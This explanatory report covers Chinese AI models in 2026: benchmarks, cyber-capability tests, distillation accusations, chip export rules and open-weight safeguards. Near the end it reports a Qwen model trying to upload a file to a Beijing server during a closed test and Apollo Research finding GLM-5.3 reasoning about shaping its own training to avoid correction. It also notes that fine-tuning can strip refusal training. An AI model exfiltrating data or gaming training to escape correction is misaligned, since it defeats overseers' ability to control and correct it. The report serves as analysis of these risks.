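|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.3 | 88.0 | 88.8 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 |
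| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | 58.3 | 66.1 | 62.6 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (professional work, Elo) | 1686 | 1747 | 1736 |
| AA-Briefcase (office projects, Elo) | 1548 | 1583 | 1495 |

The last two rows come from Artificial Analysis, an independent evaluator. GDPval-AA uses Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess in which the gap between two ratings gives an expected win rate. K3 is rated 61 points below Fable 5, so its work should beat Fable 5's about 41% of the time.

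Some of Moonshot's comparisons are less fair. In several coding tests, K3 ran in Moonshot's own agent program while its rivals ran in different ones. K3 beat Fable 5 by 42 to 35 on SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming projects, but Fable 5 hit "fallbacks" on 35% of the tasks, and Moonshot concedes that these may have lowered Fable 5's score. On DeepSWE, however, K3 scores 67.3 on the official leaderboard, almost exactly what Moonshot reported.

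*Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis also ranked K3 behind only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, concluded that China's lag had shrunk to "a matter of weeks" from six to eight months.

K3's strongest results were in web design. On the Frontend Code Arena, people compare web pages made by two models without knowing which model made which, and vote for the better one. K3 ranked first with 1679 points, becoming the first open-weight model to beat every closed model there.

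Kimi K3 was far from the best model at cyberattacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it together and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after the launch. One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model has to turn each known flaw into a working attack. It earns credit for each stage it completes, from reaching the faulty code and crashing the program to reading and writing memory and finally running any code the attacker chooses.

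K3 scored 32.2%, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% and the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. K3's score consists entirely of partial credit because it never reached the final stage. The American models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven of ten for two American models.

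Small differences in reliability at each step greatly change a model's chance of finishing the attack. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a model that managed each one 93% of the time would finish about once in ten attempts (0.93³² ≈ 0.10), while one that managed 99% would finish about seven times in ten (0.99³² ≈ 0.72). Web design leaves more room for error, since many different pages can please a voter and a misplaced button rarely ruins one. A model can also check its page by looking at a screenshot, and it has a huge amount of public web code to learn from, whereas working attacks on a modern browser are much rarer.

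The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain the gap. American companies' safeguards block many requests for attack code, so a lab that trained on their models' answers would get few examples of it. That is plausible, but a lab that had never distilled anything could show the same gap if it had focused on websites and office work.

The comparison has other limits. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities, so ordinary customers would get less help from them. The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. But K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks, and anyone with enough hardware can now run it privately. Moonshot also warns that K3 can be too proactive and "may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf".

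### How widely people use the open models

Hugging Face had counted more than 700 million downloads of Qwen models by January 2026. According to a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Chinese open-weight models' share of all tokens on OpenRouter, including DeepSeek's models, rose from about 1% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. Their average share for the year was about 13%.

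Several Western companies use these models. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company's customer service agent relied heavily on Qwen. Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, acknowledged in March 2026 that it had built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5. Databricks, an American data company, has its own customer terms for Kimi models.

These figures are only rough guides. One automated system can download the same small model thousands of times, while a bank that downloads a large model once may run it all year for its whole staff. OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices, and its data leaves out companies that buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Alibaba. Token counts are also a poor measure of spending, because people use cheaper models more freely.

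### What distillation can supply

When Alibaba distilled its large Qwen3 model into a smaller one, the smaller model could learn from the probabilities the large model gave to every possible next token. An outside customer usually sees only the finished text. A lab that wants to distil a competitor's model therefore sends it many tasks, saves the answers, discards the bad ones and trains its own model to produce the rest. The lab can also use the competitor's model to write new tasks for reinforcement learning or to grade its own model's answers.

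Distillation works well for teaching a model how to approach a task, such as planning a bug fix or deciding when to search the web, but poorly for teaching broad knowledge, which takes trillions of tokens of varied text. The student model must also be capable already, or it will imitate the style of expert answers without being able to solve new problems. The lab still has to design its model and obtain the chips to train and run it.

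On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Moonshot's requests focused on coding, data analysis, computer use and images, and later on reconstructing Claude's reasoning. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China and said the exchanges broke its terms of service.

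If each exchange came to 2,000 tokens, the total would be:

16 million × 2,000 = 32 billion tokens

*Kimi K2* reports that the model was pre-trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. All three labs' exchanges together would equal about 0.2% of that, and Moonshot's alone about 0.04%. Coding sessions can be much longer, but even at 10,000 tokens per exchange the total would be only about 1%, too little to have replaced pre-training.

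Post-training, however, can require only a few thousand good examples, as it did for Yi and Qwen3. Moonshot could have discarded 99% of the exchanges and still kept 34,000. A few tens of thousands of good examples of agent work could noticeably improve a model like K2.

### The accusations against Moonshot

On 22 July, six days after K3's launch, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot on X of distilling American models on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). He named Claude Fable 5 as a target. According to Stan (2026) in The Next Web, he also said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the US bars from sale to Chinese firms, and had used such chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Jacob Helberg, an under secretary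 of state, called the alleged distillation a "heist".

Moonshot had already denied that K3 was a distilled copy. Li (2026) reported in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* that Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, said on 21 July that the improvement came from original changes to the model's architecture. After Kratsios's post, Moonshot employee Randy Xian joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable 5 had become public on 1 July.

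The joke refutes the idea that Moonshot made K3 from Fable 5, because nobody could pre-train a model of that size in two weeks. But Moonshot could still have done some late post-training on Fable 5's answers, and the joke is irrelevant to the earlier Claude models in Anthropic's complaint. Huang Zhenxin's denial is also compatible with such training, because a company can invent a new kind of attention and still train on a competitor's answers.

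*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that outside researchers called the charges "political" and "reckless". They said officials had given no evidence, and argued that distillation is not theft of intellectual property because nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Dean Ball of OpenAI attacked K3's release because he thinks open weights reduce the returns on frontier research, but he also said distillation could not account for K3's performance.

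Anthropic's case is the stronger of the two. Anthropic gave numbers for each lab and said that details attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also said it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of release. But Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for export controls, and it did not publish records that would let outsiders check its claims. None of the three labs had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. Moonshot probably trained on Claude's answers to some extent, but how much they helped is unknown, and there is no public evidence that K3 in particular depended on them.

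The claim about chips is harder to judge. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reported that Moonshot has not disclosed which chips it used to train K3. The model card mentions running some of the benchmarks on Nvidia's H20 chips, but that does not show which chips were used for training. The two parts of Kratsios's charge also differ legally. Buying GB300 servers without a licence would be a clear breach, but renting time in foreign data centres had let Chinese labs use Nvidia chips without importing them. A US rule requiring licences for chips in data centres that supply Chinese companies with significant computing power took effect only on 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

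### Whether to ban Chinese open models

By late July, Americans were arguing over whether the government should restrict Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued for embracing Chinese AI rather than banning it. On 24 July he shared an open letter in which 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and IBM, urged Congress not to rush to restrict open models. Huang did not rebut Kratsios's evidence, and he has an obvious interest, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs AI models, regardless of who made the models.

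Supporters of restrictions worry about misuse, dependence on China and lost income for American labs. The British and American test results lend some support to the worry about misuse, because K3 helps with attacks and Moonshot cannot recall the weights. But because criminals could use a copy from anywhere, a ban would come too late to keep K3 from them and would mostly affect law-abiding American businesses. It could still make sense as a way to limit dependence on China or protect American labs' income.

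The government might also struggle to ban downloads. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that courts might treat downloading a model as a transfer of information, which US law exempts from some controls. K3's licence makes it easier to stop American cloud providers from hosting the model, because they must now sign a contract with Moonshot to sell access to it. Interconnected points out that the Commerce Department can block "transactions" with companies from rival countries, and that sanctions would forbid the contract outright. GLM-5 and Qwen3.5 require no such contract, so a ban on hosting them would be harder to defend in court.

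## September to December 2026: new flagships, Chinese chips and limits on rented computing power

Five of the eight companies brought out new flagships between late October and early December 2026:

| Company | Flagship | Date | Total parameters | Active parameters | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Open since early November |
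| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max | 16 November | 2.4 trillion | 71 billion | Closed |
| Tencent | Hunyuan 4 (Hy4) | 20 November (weights) | – | – | Open |
| Zhipu | GLM-5.4 | 23 November | 750 billion | – | Its forerunner GLM-5 is open |
| MiniMax | M4 | 3 December | 2.74 trillion | 66 billion | Promised within weeks |

Baidu's flagship is Ernie 5.5. ByteDance's is Doubao 2.1, a closed model whose successor is late. 01.AI has stopped training models of this class.

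Kimi K3.1 Pro is K3 with more post-training, so it is the same size. Moonshot wrote on its Kimi blog that it had used reinforcement learning on tasks from hundreds of fields. It also cut the price by a third, to $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Alibaba charges $1.50 and $4.50 for Qwen4-Max. According to *MiniMax发布旗舰模型M4* (刘, 2026), MiniMax charges foreign customers $0.80 and $3.10 for M4. K3's licence may have kept cloud providers from undercutting Moonshot, but rivals could still sell cheaper models of their own.

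Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max, as it had with Qwen3-Max in 2025 and the Qwen-Max models before it. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max flagship AI model without open weights*, is therefore too sweeping in presenting the closed weights as a break with earlier Qwen flagships. Alibaba still releases the weights of smaller models. In early December it released one with 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active, under the Apache 2.0 licence (TechNode, *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context*, 2026).

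Qwen4-Max and Kimi K3 have similar designs. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations* (Deutscher, 2026) describes two ways Alibaba's model reduces computation on long inputs. Some layers use Gated DeltaNet, which is closely related to K3's Kimi Delta Attention, and another mechanism skips text that the model doesn't need for its answer. Qwen4-Max also has 328 billion parameters outside its main network that work as a lookup table, so it doesn't have to repeat common calculations. On Alibaba's internal test of office work, the average cost of a task fell from $4.43 with the previous flagship to $1.67.

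### The gap to the American frontier

Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index combines ten tests, covering office work, coding, scientific questions and other areas. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page gives the model 55 points, which put it fourth in October. K3 had 44 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had 58 (Schock, 2026, *Aufholjagd: Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle*). K3.1 Pro also passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*).

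Six weeks later, the model compared much less favorably with its rivals. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on the same index. In the meantime, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra.

The same article gives a much more encouraging figure from another ranking, the Progress Index, where K3.1 Pro reached the level of a closed American model within 93 days. Both figures can be right. A gap in points compares a model with the current best, so it widens whenever an American company releases something better. A lag in months measures how long ago an American model was equally good, and later American releases don't change it once a Chinese model has matched an older one.

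Epoch AI, a research group, has an index of its own that makes the conversion easy to follow. The best score on it had been rising by about 14 points a year, or 1.2 points a month. In January 2026 Epoch estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. At the usual pace, that lag corresponds to:

7 months × 1.2 points a month ≈ 8 points

If American progress doubled in speed, a model seven months behind would be about 16 points behind. Such a speed-up may be happening now. In November, Fable 5.2 raised Epoch's record from 169 to 174, a gain that would have taken about four months at the old rate. The indices also use different tests, so a model that is strong at coding and weak at science can rank quite differently on each.

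Companies' own scores are even less reliable. Moonshot gives Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 66.4 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, just ahead of K3.1 Pro's 65.7. Alibaba's charts give the same Claude model 59.6 and Kimi K3.1 67.2. Moonshot and Alibaba differ by almost seven points on Claude, which neither of them made, and disagree about whether Claude or Kimi is better. Differences in the agent program or the time limit could easily account for this.

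Managers at ByteDance's Seed team acknowledge that it lags significantly behind OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips* (2026). They estimate that leading foreign labs pre-train on nearly 200 trillion tokens, at least half of them synthetic. Moonshot used 15.5 trillion for K2. Making 100 trillion usable synthetic tokens could mean generating 1,000 trillion and discarding 90% of them, so a shortage of chips also limits how much training data a lab can produce.

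### Chinese chips and data centres

ByteDance, one of the biggest spenders, planned to invest 160 billion yuan (about $23 billion) in 2026, including roughly 85 billion yuan for AI chips, the Financial Times reported in December 2025. Alibaba aims for 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, and Zhipu reportedly plans a 1-gigawatt centre that would run on Chinese chips. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, Zhipu's centre could power about 670,000 chips. These goals and press reports give little indication of how many chips the companies have running today.

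American companies need a licence to sell any advanced AI chip to China. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering licences for Nvidia's H200 case by case. The H200 computes about as fast as the older H100 but has more memory. Nvidia's newer GB300 remains off limits.

Chinese companies are therefore trying to use Chinese chips to train models as well as to run finished ones. Training is harder because thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly for weeks, and one failure can interrupt the whole run. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors on 19 November that the company was training its next Qwen model on chips from its semiconductor subsidiary, T-Head, according to TechNode's *Alibaba uses its own chips to train next-generation Qwen model* (2026). In TechNode's account, he did not say how much of the training would run on them.

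ByteDance says it has completed pre-training of its Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips. This goes further than Alibaba's statement, since the work is finished. But the Seed-OSS model ByteDance released in 2025 had only 36 billion parameters, and the company describes the experience as preparation for larger runs on the next generation of Chinese processors.

MiniMax has published the most technical detail. It built M4 around a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory next to an AI chip's processor (MiniMax, 2026). The working data for a million-token input can fill this memory. M4's new attention method cuts that data to a quarter as much per token. MiniMax then moves most of what remains onto ordinary solid-state drives, which are cheap but slow, and keeps only the most heavily used blocks in fast memory. To avoid waiting for the drives, the system predicts which blocks the next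 layer will need and fetches them while the current layer computes.

MiniMax says this design lets M4 produce three times as much text on Huawei's 950DT chip as Kimi K3.1 does on Nvidia's GB300, when each user receives 100 tokens a second. The 950DT has half the GB300's fast memory and 13% of its computing power. The comparison is a little misleading because the models differ too. M4 uses 66 billion parameters per token and Kimi uses 104 billion. If both chips ran M4, Nvidia's would probably win easily. Still, MiniMax's result shows that a model designed for weak chips can make them commercially useful.

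It is less clear how much of M4's training took place on Chinese chips. 刘 reports that MiniMax used them to train the model, whereas 中国宁波网's *全新模型发布 国产大模型迎来新突破* (2026) describes only running the finished model on them. MiniMax mentions "multiple chip platforms" in pre-training but does not name them.

### Renting chips abroad

Before the November rule, a company in Malaysia, for example, could buy Nvidia's best chips, install them in a local data centre and rent them to a Chinese customer. The customer would send its code and data over the internet and download the results. The chips never went to China or changed owners.

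US export law controls the movement of goods, software and technology, and the Commerce Department did not regard this kind of rental as an export. It took that position in a 2009 advisory opinion and confirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Big companies seem to have used such rentals. The New York Times reported that a firm called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in the Malaysian state of Johor, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

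*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November, closes most of this route by regulating what the chips will be used for. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that a data centre will use them to supply significant computing power to a company headquartered in China. Under US export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is Chinese, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

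The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. The H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

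That is very few chips for a frontier lab. Pre-training Kimi K2 probably took about 2.1 million chip-hours, which would take 760 chips nearly four months. K3 took at least three times as much compute, which would take the same chips about a year. A lab could still rent smaller amounts for experiments or for running its models.

A lab could not easily get round the limit by splitting a large order among several data centres, because the rule adds their chips together if the centres are networked to work as a unit. Without that networking, the lab cannot readily use them for a single training run.

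The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. A data centre that starts supplying a Chinese customer above the limit needs a licence, even if it bought its chips for another purpose. Centres that were already supplying such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence "or face future export restrictions". Officials will judge applications case by case, a softer standard than the presumption of denial that applies to Zhipu under the Entity List.

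The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on. American-owned companies are exempt if they report their shipments. A White House official accused Moonshot of using banned servers in Thailand.

Commercial recommender systems, such as those of shops and social media, are also exempt. This should help ByteDance, which needs many chips to choose videos for TikTok's users. It also makes enforcement harder, because the same chips can recommend videos and train a language model on the same day. An exporter in another country may struggle to tell which use the chips are being put to.

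The department has not declared that renting out computing power is in itself an export. Wiley's lawyers conclude that the rule considerably narrows the old exemption but does not abolish it. Morrison Foerster warns that the rule contains "contestable" assertions about whether some earlier rentals were legal, which could matter to data centres that have served Chinese labs for years.

### Delays at Zhipu and Moonshot

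The first reports of the rule's effects come from unnamed people. Two of them told The Business Times that Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November but missed the date. One said the delay was partly due to American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Zhipu had hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the same person said the new limits on computing power could delay the launch until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Zhipu did not immediately respond to the newspaper.

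The rule cannot have caused the original delay, since it had been in force for only a week. The claim about distillation is plausible but comes from only one person. If it is right, Zhipu had been relying on answers from American models more than its public statements suggest. The warning about chips implies that Zhipu, which cannot import American chips, was renting them abroad or planned to.

Zhipu instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets the model match others with 2 to 3 trillion. If independent tests confirm this, Zhipu needs GLM-5.5 less urgently.

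People familiar with the matter say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. This is a worst case, because the department can still grant licences, and Moonshot can switch to Chinese chips or get more out of existing models, as it did with K3.1 Pro. But a lab that falls another six months behind at the current pace of American progress would have trouble charging $10 per million tokens.

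Some data centres in Asia have approached American customers to replace Chinese demand, The Business Times reported. The rental price of Nvidia's B300 chip fell about 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 some weeks later. The loss of Chinese customers could explain the drop, although rental prices also fall for other reasons.

### Safeguards on models that anyone can change

Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent have added safeguards to recent models. Moonshot said it reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking skills by cutting training data before releasing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Alibaba removed data meant to improve Qwen4-Max's attack skills but kept data on finding and fixing flaws. It also trained the model to respond more safely to requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers.

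These improve on the vague promises of 2024, but how much they achieve depends largely on whether the weights are public. Alibaba can watch how customers use Qwen4-Max, block suspicious accounts and correct the model later. Moonshot can do none of this when someone runs K3.1 Pro on their own servers. If a model has only been trained to refuse, that person can undo the training with a small set of examples.

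Removing data is more robust, since a model can't explain what it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of a model's pre-training data. The model resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by training it on up to 300 million tokens of such text, but it could still use dangerous information in the prompt.

Moonshot's measure is probably weaker than this. K3.1 Pro started from the finished K3, so cutting data from its post-training could not undo what K3 had learned in pre-training. Attack and defence also overlap, because finding a flaw in order to fix it is much of an attacker's work. Franzen reports that K3.1 Pro excels at software-security tasks. K3, which attempted every attack in the British and American tests, is still available to download.

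Open models can also pose a security risk when no criminal is using them. In October the Canadian company Cohere said that Alibaba's open Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in a closed environment. A single incident doesn't establish whether the cause was a deliberate feature, a model error or something in the test, but it is a good reason to restrict an agent's internet access.

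The safety lab Apollo Research reported on 15 October that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned during training, without any prompting, about how its actions would shape future models. A model that understands how reinforcement learning works could choose its answers partly to influence how training changes it. GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting what it took to be its developers' goals. Apollo warns that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals, because a model might behave well in training to avoid correction. The finding does not show that GLM-5.3 has harmful aims.

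### China's draft export controls

China's government may soon have more control over which model weights its companies publish abroad. On 16 October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne, the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but would still let foreigners use them through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Foreign customers could therefore keep using closed models run from China, such as Qwen4-Max.

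The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, so it would not affect copies of K3 or GLM-5. New open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing procedure, which would still let officials delay or refuse a release before the weights go online. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

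Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, ChinaTalk reported. MiniMax could be an early test of this rule, since it plans to publish M4's weights a few weeks after the launch, according to 爱范儿's *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026). If M4 falls under one of the 23 headings, the company will have to register before publishing the weights.
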